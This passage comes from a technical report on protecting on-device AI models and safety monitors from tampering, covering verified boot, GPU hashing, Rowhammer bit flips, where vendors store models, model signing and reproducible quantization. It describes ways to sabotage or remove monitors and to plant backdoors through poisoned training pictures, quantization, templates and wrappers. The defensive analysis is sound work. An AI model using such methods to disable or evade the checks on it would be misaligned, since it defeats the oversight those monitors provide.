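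Unlike the maker's signature, a signature from odsign shows that trusted code on this phone produced the file, which the maker never saw. That is good enough for compiled libraries, because the phone can always recompile them from the source in verified packages.

This scheme would give less assurance for an AI model that changes on the device. Suppose a phone trains a small adapter each night on its owner's messages. The training would have to run while other programs are active, hours after the phone has erased K₃₀. The phone therefore couldn't sign the adapter until the next start, and malware could replace it before then. If the adapter later failed its check, the phone couldn't recreate it from signed files alone, because the training also used the messages. Even if the adapter were perfectly protected from tampering, it might have learned from messages that an attacker sent to influence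 it.

### The cost of checking very large models

Checking blocks on demand saves a lot of work if a program uses only part of a partition. It saves much less with a typical language model, which uses nearly all its weights to produce each word. The phone has to read and hash all 786,432 blocks of weights and the 6,193 blocks of the tree before it can give its first answer. dm-verity spreads this work over the loading time but doesn't avoid it.

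In *Sentry*, Gan and Ghodsi (2025) measured hashing times on a workstation with a 64-core processor. Hashing GPT2-XL, an 8.6 GB language model with 1.6 billion weights, took up to 26 seconds, depending on the hash function. At the slowest rate, about a third of a gigabyte per second, the 3 GiB model would take about 10 seconds.

Models in data centres can be far larger. Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, estimate that a CPU can need several minutes to compute a SHA-256 hash of a 100 GB model, and tens of minutes for one approaching 1 TB. They estimate that hashing 10,000 model variants of 50 GB each would take a company 50 to 100 hours. These figures are best read as orders of magnitude, because the last one implies a speed of 1.4 to 2.8 GB per second, at which a 100 GB model would take only 36 to 72 seconds, not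 several minutes.

Both pairs of researchers propose to hash models on the GPU, which will run them anyway. An ordinary hash of a long file is sequential because each step needs the result of the previous one. With a hash tree, thousands of GPU threads can each hash a different block. With their best memory layout, Gan and Ghodsi's GPU program was between 11 and 269 times as fast as the CPU. The gains for SHA-256 were smaller, between 1.1 and 30 times across layouts and models, because modern CPUs have special instructions for that function. The comparison somewhat favours the GPU because it used a parallel tree on the GPU and a sequential hash on the CPU, although a 64-core CPU could also divide a tree among its cores.

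Spoczynski and Melara claim that GPUs can cut the time to check a 100 GB model from minutes to seconds. The best GPUs could in principle go faster still, since they can read up to 3 TB per second from their own memory, but copying the weights from the main computer at about 32 GB per second takes around three seconds. Even the slow check adds little time for a model that the company loads once and runs for weeks. The delay becomes a burden when servers load different models all day, and a company may then be tempted to check once and trust the stored result.

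Hashing on the GPU also closes a security gap. If the CPU checks the weights and then copies them to the GPU, an attacker who controls the path between the two can change the weights after the check. Gan and Ghodsi instead hash the weights after they arrive in GPU memory.

### After the model is in memory

dm-verity and Apple's signed system volume check data on its way from storage into memory. Afterwards the kernel's ordinary protections have to keep other programs from changing it. An attacker who takes over the kernel can rewrite the classifier's weights, or its threshold, while every hash on the storage chip remains correct. A restart gets rid of such a change because the phone loads the original weights again, but a monitor that was off for an afternoon may already have failed at its job.

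Memory can also change without any program writing to it. In many memory chips, accessing one row of cells very frequently can flip bits in neighbouring rows from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. This effect, called Rowhammer, was already known in the main memory of computers and phones. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) demonstrated it on an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a graphics card for workstations and cloud servers, and then tested how a single flipped bit affects an AI model.

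They attacked five well-known image classifiers that store each weight in 16 bits. For each flip they made 50 attempts, each on a different weight, and reported the worst result. One flip reduced the models' average accuracy from 71.26 per cent to 0.08 per cent, no better than guessing among the test's thousand categories. A second flip did about the same damage, and two others had almost no effect.

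The difference comes from the position of the flipped bit. In a 16-bit weight, five bits store the exponent, which sets the size of the number. Turning the highest of these from 0 to 1 multiplies an ordinary weight by 65,536, so a weight of 0.5 becomes 32,768 and swamps the network's calculations. The two harmless flips hit bits that store the digits after the first, and changed their weights by a few per cent at most.

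This attack could sabotage a safety monitor but wouldn't let the attacker control it. The monitor's scores would become useless, which a maker might notice. More precise attacks may be possible, since Lin and colleagues cite earlier work that used bit flips on CPUs to plant backdoors in models. Their own attack required the attacker to run programs on the same GPU as the victim, with error correction turned off. They found no flips on two other NVIDIA cards, an A100 and an RTX 3080, but they don't take this as proof that those cards are safe.

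The main defence in 2025 was error-correcting code (ECC), extra bits that let the memory system repair one flipped bit in a small group and detect two. Lin and colleagues found that turning it on would stop their attack and slow AI programs by 3 to 10 per cent. They also suggested making it harder to predict where data is placed in memory, and noted that giving each customer a separate part of the GPU's memory prevents this kind of tampering between customers.

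A year later, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) showed in *GPUThor* that ECC alone was no longer enough. They caused several flips in the same small group of bits on an RTX A6000 with ECC turned on. Some of these errors crashed the GPU, about once an hour on average. Others got past the correction and let the researchers gain administrator rights. Someone with those rights can alter weights in memory directly instead of flipping them one bit at a time.

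NVIDIA responded in August 2026 with guidance, which OSG (2026), a consortium that shares computing power among researchers, passed on to its members. NVIDIA recommends combining ECC with an IOMMU, hardware that restricts which parts of the main computer's memory a GPU can reach. It also advises operators to watch for memory errors and unexpected resets, and to use its data-centre products where they need more assurance. According to NVIDIA, a properly configured IOMMU can block or substantially limit the route to administrator rights on the main computer. Lin and colleagues had already assumed that the IOMMU was on, so the protection depends heavily on how it is configured.

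The device can also periodically rehash the weights in memory. Spoczynski and Melara argue that faster hashing makes this practical, and one of their example commands repeats the check every 30 seconds. This would catch a flipped bit whatever its cause, provided the checking program still worked. But the altered weights could remain in use for up to 30 seconds, enough time for a robot moving at 1.5 metres per second to travel 45 metres.

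## Where devices now keep their AI models and monitors

The boot checks and the hash tree protect only the files on the partitions they cover. Makers of phones and PCs keep many of their AI models elsewhere, often so they can replace a model without releasing a new operating system. Microsoft's *Windows Copilot+ AI components*, for example, explains that separate updates let the company improve its models between larger Windows releases.

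A device maker can put a model in the system image, under the same signature as the kernel. It can also deliver the model in a signed extension image, a sealed disk image that the system checks and attaches to itself, as Apple does on Macs and iPhones. Or it can have a separately updated system component manage the model. Google does this on Android, where the AICore service runs the small language model Gemini Nano, and Microsoft does it on Windows with its Phi Silica model. An ordinary app, such as the Chrome browser, can also download a model into its own storage.

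| Placement | Example | Who can replace the model | How fast | Restart or new system release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the system image | A classifier in Android's system partition | The device maker, with a newly signed image | Weeks to months | Both |
| Signed extension image | Apple Intelligence models | The maker, with a newly sealed image | Usually around a system update, possibly between updates | No new system image; macOS attaches the images at start-up |
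| Separately updated system component | Gemini Nano in AICore, Phi Silica in Windows | The company that runs the update service | About monthly for Phi Silica | No new system release; AICore updates models in the background |
| An ordinary app's own storage | Gemini Nano in Chrome | The app's developer, and any program that can write to the app's files | At any time | Neither |

Companies often say that a model is "part of the operating system". Apple says this about the AI features in its 2026 systems, Microsoft about its AI components, and the phone maker HMD about a nudity filter. The phrase fits any of the first three rows, so it doesn't show who can replace the model.

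### Apple Intelligence: sealed images outside the sealed volume

Apple Intelligence is a set of AI features, such as summarising messages and rewriting text, that run partly on the device. Howard Oakley, who writes about the inner workings of Macs, used the start-up log of a Mac with macOS 15.5 to locate the models. He reported in The Eclectic Light Company's *Cryptexes, AI and Creedence Clearwater Revival* that the Mac attached 23 additional sealed disk images, totalling 7.2 GB, in 0.78 seconds.

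Apple calls such an image a cryptex, short for "cryptographically sealed extension". A cryptex contains its own file system. macOS makes the contents appear as a folder among its other files, a step called grafting. Apple first used cryptexes on a special iPhone for security researchers and later moved Safari and some shared system code into them.

Apple explains that this lets it fix Safari and important system libraries without resealing the system volume. The device asks Apple's signing service for a new ticket, a signed list of measurements that is valid only on that device. It then patches the disk image and starts using the new version after a restart, although on a Mac, Safari itself only has to be reopened. The user can later remove all such fixes and go back to the versions from the last full update. Apple first used the current form of this system publicly in March 2026, according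 to TidBITS's *Apple Relaunches Background Security Improvements with WebKit Patch* (2026). Apple's account covers browser and library code but not AI models, so the main evidence about the models is Oakley's log.

The Mac began attaching the 23 images about five seconds after the ones for Safari and the system code, and it handled them one at a time. The first contained a component for making text more concise. The log entries for it show these steps:

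1. macOS validates the signed file that comes with the image, in a format called Image4. Both the payload and the manifest pass. The name of the function that does this suggests that the payload is the image's root hash.
2. The kernel opens the disk image and starts to graft it onto the Data volume, the writable volume that also contains the user's files.
3. The kernel works out whether it has to authenticate the root hash. It notes that this is a release version of the software and that the owner has not turned off the signed system volume, and it concludes that authentication is required.
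4. The kernel validates the root hash on the disk.
5. The kernel completes the graft, and programs can now open the files.

The five steps took about four milliseconds for this 46 MB image. To read and hash all 7.2 GB in 0.78 seconds, macOS would have had to process more than 9 GB per second, which is hard to believe for a desktop computer working on one image at a time. It almost certainly checks only the root hash at this point and checks the other blocks when a program reads them, as dm-verity does on Android.

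One of the 23 images is the list of certification authorities that the Mac trusts, which is unrelated to AI. The others include a language model with "3B" in its name, presumably for three billion weights, a smaller language model, an image generator, and components for tasks such as proofreading and replying to mail. Two have "safety guardrail" in their names, one for language and one for generated code. These are presumably monitors, though Oakley knew only their names and did not test them.

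The files are on the Data volume, even though their folder's path begins with /System. macOS joins the Data volume to the sealed system volume at many points so that the two look like one. Apple's seal on the system volume therefore doesn't cover the guardrails, and each depends on its own seal. In The Eclectic Light Company's *Boot disk structure in macOS, iOS and iPadOS, and AI cryptexes*, Oakley reports finding the same arrangement on an iPhone and an iPad.

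In January 2026 he repeated the exercise with macOS 26.2. According to The Eclectic Light Company's *Which cryptexes does macOS Tahoe load?*, the number of images had risen to 28. Apple had added ten, including one that suggests items for the Reminders app, and removed five. The language guardrail was among those removed, but the guardrail for generated code remained. Apple may still be checking language with another model or a check delivered some other way, but the removal shows that it can withdraw a monitor from this collection between two versions of macOS. Most owners would have no reason to notice, because macOS normally hides the images.

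This account is Oakley's reading, as an outsider, of log entries that Apple's engineers wrote for themselves, and he says he doesn't know what PFK, the log's label for the AI volumes, stands for. He infers that the AI and system images all arrived with the macOS 15.5 update, because their entries include the same compilation time, to the second. He may be reading too much into that match, since the time could equally be when Apple compiled the kernel code that writes the entries, which wouldn't show how old the models are.

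Other evidence suggests that Apple can deliver models separately. In the log, a service called mobileassetd requests the graft, and MacRumors' *macOS 15.4 Beta 'Hides' Amount of Storage Used by Apple Intelligence* (2025) describes the framework behind it as a way to download and update models without a full system update. Apple warns that the models, which take up as much as 14 GB on some devices, may temporarily need more space "during and shortly after a software update", while the device downloads new models and removes old ones. It also says that Apple Intelligence may stop working after a user changes Siri's language, until the new language has downloaded. So the models usually change with the system's version, but they are delivered outside the system image.

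#### Removing a model without breaking its seal

Users can still delete AI models on a device with a sealed system image. *Mandatory Apple Intelligence* (Tsai, 2026) collects complaints that the first test version of macOS 27 had no switch for turning Apple Intelligence off. In October 2026, Tsai added a note about RemoveMacAI, a standalone tool that removes the models. It uses Apple's own asset service to delete them, then redirects future downloads to a closed port on the same Mac so that they fail. The tool doesn't directly edit files under /System, and it doesn't turn off System Integrity Protection, the macOS feature that keeps even administrators from altering system files.

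A member of Apple's staff explained on the Apple Developer Forums that the on-device model is part of the operating system, but that apps must keep checking whether it is available because some devices are too old for it and some users turn it off.

### A nudity filter in a children's phone

HMD, the Finnish company best known for making Nokia phones, launched the HMD Fuse in Britain in August 2025. The phone comes with HarmBlock, a nudity filter from the British company SafeToNet. HMD (2025) called the Fuse the world's first smartphone for children that blocks nude content across the camera and apps.

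Some of the launch publicity made much stronger claims. Free Press Journal's *HMD Fuse Smartphone Launched Just For Kids* said the filter's place deep in the operating system made it "tamper-proof". TechRadar's *'It could change lives'* reported that SafeToNet's founder, Richard Pursey, claimed nobody could remove, trick or work around it.

HMD's own support page, *Can the HarmBlock AI be removed or circumvented?*, makes narrower claims. It says that the user can't uninstall the filter, because it is part of the operating system, or bypass it with a VPN, a service that reroutes the phone's internet traffic. Both claims are plausible. A VPN changes only how a picture reaches the phone, which makes no difference to a filter that examines what is on the screen.

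According to the same page, a parent can disable the filter in a companion app called HarmBlock+ Parent. That is a sensible feature, but it is hard to reconcile with HMD's description of the filter on the product page as "always on". The trusted base for the policy "this phone shows no nudity" therefore includes the parent's phone, the parent's account and whatever service carries the command to the child's phone. A teenager who knows the parent's passcode can turn the filter off without changing any signed file.

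HMD says in *What is the purpose of the HarmBlock AI?* that it can't guarantee the filter is perfectly accurate. In *How accurate is HarmBlock AI?*, it gives a weighted average of "up to 95%" for identifying explicit and neutral content. That figure comes from SafeToNet's own tests, and HMD warns that results may differ in real life. SafeToNet acknowledges in *Accuracy, Mistakes, and Borderline Content* that the filter sometimes blocks harmless content and sometimes misses harmful content.

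An average like this doesn't show how much nudity gets through. If neutral pictures made up 90 per cent of the weight and the filter got 99 per cent of them right, it could catch only 59 per cent of the explicit pictures and still average 95 per cent. The filter may well catch far more than that, but a parent can't tell without the miss rate for explicit pictures.

TechRadar also reports that HarmBlock takes a snapshot of the screen every six to seven seconds. If that is the only check, a picture shown for three seconds will fall between snapshots more than half the time, however good the classifier is. The reporter tried the phone at the launch event and found that the filter worked within seconds, which fits this interval. That delay is reasonable for stopping a video call but less adequate for keeping a child from glimpsing a photograph.

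These limits have little to do with whether someone can alter the filter's files. HMD's description suggests the first row of the table, a classifier inside the system image, but "part of the operating system" could also mean a preinstalled system app with its own updates. Android installs updates to such an app on the writable userdata partition and uses them instead of the copy in the system image. The difference would affect how quickly SafeToNet could replace the classifier, but not whether a child could uninstall the filter.

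### Gemini Nano and SafetyCore on Android

AICore, which is available on phones with Android 14 or later, keeps one copy of Gemini Nano for many apps to share. An app sends AICore text and gets back a result. Google says AICore handles the model's distribution and updates. AICore has no direct internet access and fetches new models through Private Compute Services, a separate open-source program.

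According to Google's *About Android AICore*, the phone downloads a new version of a model in the background and keeps the old one for up to three days. If the new version causes an error, the phone can switch back at once instead of downloading several gigabytes again. Until the old version is deleted, the phone has two genuine versions of the model and can use either.

Google can replace AICore's model overnight, but it can change the list of system packages allowed to connect directly to AICore only through a full Android system update. An attacker who wanted to add a package to that list would have to defeat the protections of the system image.

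The safety monitor is in the same service as the model. Zhang and Couque (2024) explain in *An introduction to privacy and safety for Gemini Nano* that AICore runs both the prompt and the model's result through safety filters before it passes anything to the app. This is a good way to ensure that the monitor is always invoked, because the app can reach the model only through AICore. However, the filters don't cover an app that supplies its own model.

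In June 2026 Google moved AICore from the Play Store's ordinary apps to Android's list of system services, according to Jetstream's *Android AICore Migrates to System Services*. Google now updates AICore through the system services channel. The move doesn't extend the system image's signature to the downloaded weights.

SafetyCore is a separate Google service that classifies content for other apps. Google introduced it in October 2024 for phones with Android 9 or later. Android 9 dates from 2018, and many phones that run it will never receive another system image, so Google could hardly have reached them through a system update. Google's *Understanding Android System SafetyCore* says that the service classifies content entirely on the phone and only when an app requests it. Google also points to transparency logs for verifying its claims about the package.

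Google recommends keeping SafetyCore installed, which implies that users can remove it. A company spokesperson told The Hacker News (2025) that users control SafetyCore and that apps call it only through optional features. One such feature is the nudity warning in Google Messages. According to Google's *Sensitive content warnings for supervised users*, a supervised child who tries to forward a nude image sees a screen with a link to safety advice, a button to go back and a button to forward the image anyway. The child can send the image without tampering with the classifier, so putting the classifier in the system image would add very little protection.

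### Phi Silica and the other AI components in Windows

Microsoft supplies Phi Silica with Windows on Copilot+ PCs, which have a processor designed for AI, and updates the model through Windows Update. Microsoft's *KB5096570* (2026) describes one such update, which downloads and installs automatically and replaces the previous release. The PC must already have the latest cumulative update for its version of Windows. Microsoft can therefore change the model without a new version of Windows, but a PC that is behind on system updates won't get the new model.

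New versions of Phi Silica arrive about once a month. Microsoft's *Release information for AI components* lists updates on 25 April, 28 May and 26 June 2025, with separate packages for different processor types from May onwards.

Owners have much less control over these components than Microsoft, which can change even the ones that owners can't remove. Notebookcheck's *Windows 11 ships nine AI components, you can delete one* reported in August 2026 that the one removable component was the image generator. Microsoft had made the image generator a separate package on 28 July, the same day it added the option to remove it. The update that added this option also installed new versions of four other components. Semantic Analysis, which had 24 entries in Microsoft's list by then, has no off switch.

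Unlike Android phones and Macs, an ordinary Windows PC also has no single seal over its whole system volume. Once Windows has installed a model, permissions are the model file's main protection, and a determined administrator can change them.

### Gemini Nano in Chrome

Google also offers Gemini Nano through Chrome on desktop computers, where the browser downloads the model into its own storage. According to Google's *Understand built-in model management in Chrome*, Chrome deletes the model if free disk space drops below a threshold, if a company's policy disables the feature, or if the user hasn't met the other conditions for 30 days. It may do this even while the model is answering a prompt. Chrome doesn't download the model again until an application requests it.

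Losing a safety monitor is harder to plan for than losing a writing aid. Google told 9to5Google in 2026 that this model powers scam detection in Chrome, and that users can now turn off and remove it in the browser's settings. A malicious program might also be able to weaken scam detection without altering Chrome's files. It could fill the disk with junk until Chrome deletes the model, which would work unless Chrome has another way to detect scams.

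### What "cannot be replaced at runtime" means

When a maker says that nobody can replace a model at runtime, the claim is that nothing running on the device can make the system use different weights. Which version of this claim a maker can support depends on where the device keeps the model.

For a model in the system image, the claim holds against a malicious app, the ordinary user of a locked phone, and even a thief who opens the phone. An attacker who takes over the kernel can still make it false until the next restart by changing the weights in memory or making a different file appear in place of the signed one.

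Apple's sealed images protect nearly as well against substitution, as long as the kernel enforces the check and refuses outdated images. They protect less well against deletion, because they are on a writable volume and Apple's own asset service can remove them. An administrator with a tool such as RemoveMacAI can therefore delete a model but can't choose its replacement.

The update systems for AICore and Phi Silica are designed to replace models at runtime, so the claim that the models can't be replaced at runtime can only mean that other programs can't replace them. On Android, the kernel keeps apps out of each other's files, which is enough to stop a malicious app. But if an attacker defeats the kernel and edits the downloaded weights, the change may survive a restart unless the service checks the files whenever it loads them. An insider who controls the update service could still replace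 the models on millions of devices within days, without waiting for a system release.

A model in an ordinary app's storage has the weakest protection. Phones separate apps from one another, but on desktop computers a program can usually write to any file that belongs to the user who runs it. Malware that the user runs by mistake may therefore be able to replace the model's weights without special privileges. The user can also replace them, so a monitor stored this way can't restrain the user.

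Quick replacement also lets a maker fix a classifier's mistakes sooner. If teenagers discover a kind of picture that the classifier misses, a maker that keeps the classifier in its system image may need months to correct it on every phone, while Google could send out a new one in days. A designer can get some of the benefits of both approaches by splitting the monitor. The system image would contain the code that calls the classifier, a public key for checking new weights, and a rule to blur everything if no valid weights are present. The maker could then replace the weights every month, and an attacker who deleted them would only make the phone blur everything.

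## What a signature on a model proves

A phone that downloads new classifier weights every month has to tell genuine weights from altered ones. The maker can sign the weights separately from the system image and put the matching public key in the image. A successful signature check proves that someone with the private key signed exactly these bytes.

A signature on a model doesn't prove that the signer trained the model, trained it well or tested it. Suppose a supplier of training pictures slips in several hundred nude photographs that contain a small yellow sticker, all labelled harmless. The classifier learns to give a low score to any picture with the sticker. The maker's test pictures contain no stickers, so the maker doesn't notice the problem and signs the weights. Every phone then correctly verifies the signature but fails to blur nude pictures that contain the sticker. Because only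 the maker can change the signed weights, nobody else can remove the backdoor.

Signing a classifier doesn't make it more accurate. If it missed 1 per cent of nude pictures before the maker signed it, it will still miss about 1 per cent of similar ones, and a classifier that missed 40 per cent would pass the same signature check. The maker could also sign a file of test results. This would prove that the maker had claimed a miss rate of 1 per cent, but someone would have to repeat the test to find out whether the claim was true.

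The signer's identity also doesn't settle which model the phone has received. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, points out that a check on identity alone accepts anything the signer has ever signed. If the maker also signs a classifier that sorts holiday photographs, an attacker could put it in the nudity classifier's place. The phone therefore has to check the model's name and version as well. (An outdated version of the right model raises a similar problem, which calls for rollback protection.)

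### From a folder of files to one signature

The OpenSSF Model Signing format, or OMS, comes from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group. It works with any file type and with models of any size. For tinyllama, the small language model with five files, the procedure is as follows:

1. The signing program computes a hash of each file, for example with SHA-256.
2. It writes a manifest, which according to *model-signing 1.1.1*, the documentation of the project's own program, pairs each file's path with its hash. The five hashes take up 160 bytes.
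3. It signs the manifest with the private key.
4. It saves the manifest, the signature and any certificates in one small file that accompanies the model. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains that this avoids having separate files for the manifest and the signature.
5. The user's program checks the signature on the manifest, hashes the model's files again and compares the results with the list.

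The last step fails even if someone has edited only the tokenizer. It also fails if someone has swapped the names of two files, because the manifest includes the paths. The checking program should also reject files that aren't in the manifest. Otherwise an attacker could leave every signed file alone and add an adapter that the runtime loads automatically.

Signing doesn't alter the model's files, so a company can sign a model that existing programs already use. Maruseac and colleagues also reserve a place in the format for further details, which could include training data sources and model versions. A signature over such details would show who supplied them, but it would still verify if a statement about the training data were false.

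### Bare keys, certificates and short-lived identities

OMS lets the signer choose the key. The simplest option is a bare key pair. The signer keeps the private key, preferably in a hardware device, and gives the public key to everyone who needs to check signatures. This works well for a phone maker, because the system image can carry the public key and protect it from replacement. Strangers on the internet first need a trustworthy way to get the key, so a bare key pair suits them less well.

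With a certificate chain, the user needs to trust only the authority at the top. A company can then give each team a separate key, and the phone will accept a new team's key without a system update. A signer can also sign its own certificate, but then nobody else vouches for the name on it, so users have to obtain that certificate as carefully as they would a key with no certificate.

The third option uses Sigstore, a public service for signing software. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* recommends it as the default. The training system proves its identity through OpenID Connect, a standard that lets one service confirm a login to another. Sigstore's certificate authority then issues a certificate for that identity, valid just long enough to sign one model. Sigstore records the signature and the certificate in a transparency log, and the signer publishes proof of that record with the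 model. Users can therefore check the signature years after the certificate expires.

This leaves no long-lived private key to steal, but anyone who takes over the developer's account or the training system can still sign. The log helps the company notice such a signature if someone there reads it. Users also have to specify whose signature they expect. An attacker can get a valid certificate in their own name, so a Sigstore signature alone proves very little about a model.

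Kliukovkin recommends keys or ordinary certificates for servers that are cut off from the internet, because Sigstore checks need access to Sigstore's public infrastructure. The same reasoning applies to a warehouse robot without a reliable connection.

### Who signs and who checks

Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, this made NGC the first major model hub to do so. The paper gives the example of a signed copy of Llama 3.1, which Meta trained. The signature proves that NVIDIA published this copy, but users have to trust that NVIDIA obtained the same weights Meta trained.

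NVIDIA signs its models just before publishing them. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny et al., 2025) recommends signing earlier, during training, and checking the signature each time someone uses the model. If an insider alters the weights between training and publication, the altered weights will not match a signature from the training system, but they will match one that the publisher adds after the change.

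Checking model signatures is much less established than signing models. NVIDIA sells NIM, packaged software that downloads and runs a model. NIM automatically compares the downloaded files with stored checksums, but NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* describes the signature check as a separate procedure. The customer looks up the model's version, downloads the model, its signature and NVIDIA's certificate, and runs a command. As written, these steps check a separately downloaded copy, which may not be the one NIM has loaded.

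Kliukovkin, who contributes to KServe (an open-source system for running models on clusters of servers), wrote in 2026 that checking at this stage "remains manual". That is one contributor's judgement, not a survey finding, though NVIDIA's instructions are consistent with it. One add-on can check signatures automatically, but only for the workloads an operator assigns to it.

He has proposed that KServe itself check models as it downloads them. In the strict setting, the server won't start if a hash is wrong, the signature is missing or the checking program crashes. The rule about missing signatures is essential because an attacker who can replace a model can usually delete the signature next to it. The KServe community was still reviewing the proposal when he described it.

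The time it takes is a poor reason to skip the check. Kliukovkin downloaded 140 GB of random data, the size of a model with 70 billion weights, in about 37 minutes. Hashing the data as it arrived added less than 0.1 per cent to that time. Hashing it in a separate pass afterwards added 53 per cent, because the server had to read everything from disk again. He ran these tests on a single server and did not measure how long the signature check itself takes.

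### Converting a signed model for a phone

TinyLlama uses 16 bits for each of its 1.1 billion weights. To save memory, a phone maker might convert them to 4 bits each, a step called quantization. The converter divides the weights into small blocks and stores a scale for each block and a whole number for each weight.

A block might have the weights 0.12, −0.31, 0.07 and 0.28. A 4-bit code can hold the whole numbers from −7 to 7, so the converter might choose a scale of 0.31 ÷ 7, or about 0.0443. Dividing each weight by the scale and rounding gives 3, −7, 2 and 6. When the phone multiplies these codes by the scale, it gets about 0.133, −0.310, 0.089 and 0.266. These are close to the original weights, and the codes take up a quarter of the space.

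The new file is about 0.55 GB plus the scales, and its hash is completely different. It fails the check against the developer's signature, as it should, because the developer signed different bytes. Comparing the hashes can't show whether the conversion also added a backdoor.

The converter could sign the new file, which would prove who made it, but a dishonest converter could also sign a backdoored file. To show that the new file comes from the signed original, someone has to repeat the conversion and get the same bytes.

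### Can anyone repeat the conversion?

*What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examines how often an outsider could find everything needed to repeat a model's conversion to GGUF, a popular file format for running quantized models on one's own computer. In August 2026, Liu and Tsai took the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face and excluded two that contained no weights in that format. For each of the remaining 198, they checked whether an outsider could find the original weights, the calibration data (statistics the converter uses to identify which weights matter most), the version of the conversion program, and details of how that program was compiled.

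None of the 198 met the standard. For 148, an outsider could obtain the weights and calibration data, on a generous reading that accepts the original developer's public weights. Publishers named the release of the conversion program on 19 of the model pages, but nobody recorded the compiler, the processor type and the relevant arithmetic setting. GGUF has no standard field for these details, which partly explains why none met the standard. The result doesn't mean that a conversion can't be repeated.

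Liu and Tsai tried to reproduce two files from each of four repositories whose publisher had released unusually full information. With only the information on the model pages, they reproduced one of the eight files. After supplying two missing details, they reproduced seven of the eight on a PC processor and five on an Arm processor of the kind phones use.

One detail was the precision of each part of the model. The publisher had labelled a file as 4-bit but kept some parts at higher precision. The other was how the processor calculates a × b + c. Some programs round after the multiplication and again after the addition, while others do both in one operation and round once. The results differ very slightly, but in a close case the difference can make the converter choose a different scale and write different codes. In a test of four file types, forcing the program to round twice made the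 two processors' outputs identical. This had hardly any effect on quality. A standard measure of prediction error went from 10.744 to 10.750.

The eighth file came from an older release, and none of the six configurations they tried reproduced it. They also failed to reproduce a publisher's calibration data from the same text. Their version differed by only a few thousandths of a percent, but using it changed 141 of the 335 parts of the converted model. An outsider therefore needs the publisher's exact calibration file to reproduce the converted model.

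A checker that tolerates small differences can miss deliberate tampering. Liu and Tsai tested statistical limits wide enough to accept honest conversions from several kinds of computer. In a model with 1.1 billion 4-bit weights, an attacker could hide about two million small, evenly scattered changes within those limits. More troublingly, they got a model to complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot", using edits aimed at that one word and too small for the statistics to flag.

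The proposed remedy therefore depends on exact matches. Whoever converts a model would sign a manifest of all the inputs, including the hash of the original weights, the precision of each part, the calibration file and the compiler settings. The conversion program would round consistently by default. Independent volunteers would repeat conversions and publish the results in a transparency log, so that ordinary users could look up a result without repeating the conversion themselves. As of September 2026, the developers of llama.cpp, the conversion program in the study, had not yet adopted the proposed change to rounding.

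The results support this remedy for recent files from that program, but the trial is small. Counting an IBM model that was also reproduced, it covers five repositories from three model families, and all the files came from one publisher. The trial did not include conversion methods that run on GPUs.

Repeating a conversion also can't reveal a fault in the original weights. Liu and Tsai cite a 2025 attack by Egashira and colleagues in which the developer prepares weights that behave well at full precision and badly after quantization. Liu and Tsai didn't get this attack to work in a preliminary run on a small model. In such an attack, the developer's signature would be valid, the conversion would be done as claimed, and every repeat would give the same result. A phone maker should therefore measure the classifier's miss rate again after conversion. Rounding 300 million weights may change that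 rate even without an attack.

### Changing the output without touching the weights

If a signature covers only a model's weights, someone can change the surrounding files without invalidating it. One of these files is the template, the text into which a program inserts the user's message before sending the result to the model. Liu and Tsai cite two 2026 studies in which researchers put backdoors in templates without changing the weights.

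In *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (August 2026), Arif, Lou and Zheng demonstrated a similar attack using a wrapper, the code that builds the prompt and formats the model's answer, and metadata, a file of settings that the wrapper reads. They hid a marker in the wrapper and put two hashes in the metadata, one of the marker, computed with a secret key, and one of the wrapper. If both hashes matched when the program ran, the wrapper changed the answer, for example by adding a banner at the top. Someone who inspected only the metadata would find two meaningless strings of characters.

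In tests on 15 language and vision models, the attack's hidden condition worked every time, as expected of ordinary code. In the five main tests, the altered output survived formatting and other processing in 91 to 100 per cent of cases. In a simulated system that checked signatures on the weights but not on the wrapper or metadata, the rate was still 75 to 82 per cent. The attack never touches the weights, so there is no obvious reason for signatures on them to reduce its success, and the exact drop probably means little.

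Arif and colleagues conclude that signing the whole bundle blocks the attack by construction. Changing either file changes its hash, so the signature check fails before the program runs. But if the attacker signs the altered bundle under his own name and the user trusts that name, every file will pass. The attack also needs its secret key at run time, which whoever sets up the program supplies from outside the bundle, so a signed file can still behave differently depending on unsigned settings.

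### What a complete signature has to cover

For a safety monitor, a signature has to cover everything that can change a decision.

| Part | What an attacker could do if it were left out |
|---|---|
| Weights | Make the classifier give nearly every picture a low score |
| Tokenizer and configuration | Make the model read "deny" as "allow" |
| Adapters | Change the results of a base model whose own files are intact |
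| Templates | Add an instruction to approve every request |
| Thresholds | Raise the limit to 1, so that the phone blurs nothing |
| Runtime | Skip the monitor or ignore its answer |

OMS can cover the first five if the signer puts them in one folder. The runtime is harder to cover because it usually comes from another developer and serves many models. It may also include the program that checks the signature, and a program can't reliably verify itself. On a phone, the system image's signature can cover the runtime.

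Signing the parts together also keeps them in the right combination. If new weights tend to produce lower scores, a threshold of 0.8 that worked well with the old weights may let far more nudity through. If the files were signed separately, an attacker could combine the new weights with the old threshold, and each file would still pass its own signature check.

### Checking the weights as they reach the GPU

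The usual check covers files on disk before the program loads them. Kliukovkin acknowledges that another program with access to the same storage could change the files between the check and the load. Sentry, which Gan and Ghodsi built to hash models on the GPU, narrows this gap by checking the weights once they are in GPU memory.

The signing step takes little time and disk space. Gan and Ghodsi measured 8.94 milliseconds to sign a record with one hash for the whole model. Sentry can also store a hash for each layer, which lets a developer show that fine-tuning changed only certain layers. For ResNet152, an image classifier with 932 layers, signing this longer record took 38.4 milliseconds, and the record added 0.11 per cent to the model's size on disk.

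Memory use can be the bigger problem. A GPU program usually scatters a model's layers across memory. Sentry's simplest method copies them into one continuous block before hashing. For GPT2-XL, an 8.6 GB model, the copy takes another 8.6 GB. A second method hashes each layer where it is and needs only 54 MB extra. It was also usually the fastest method, so there is little reason to copy the layers.

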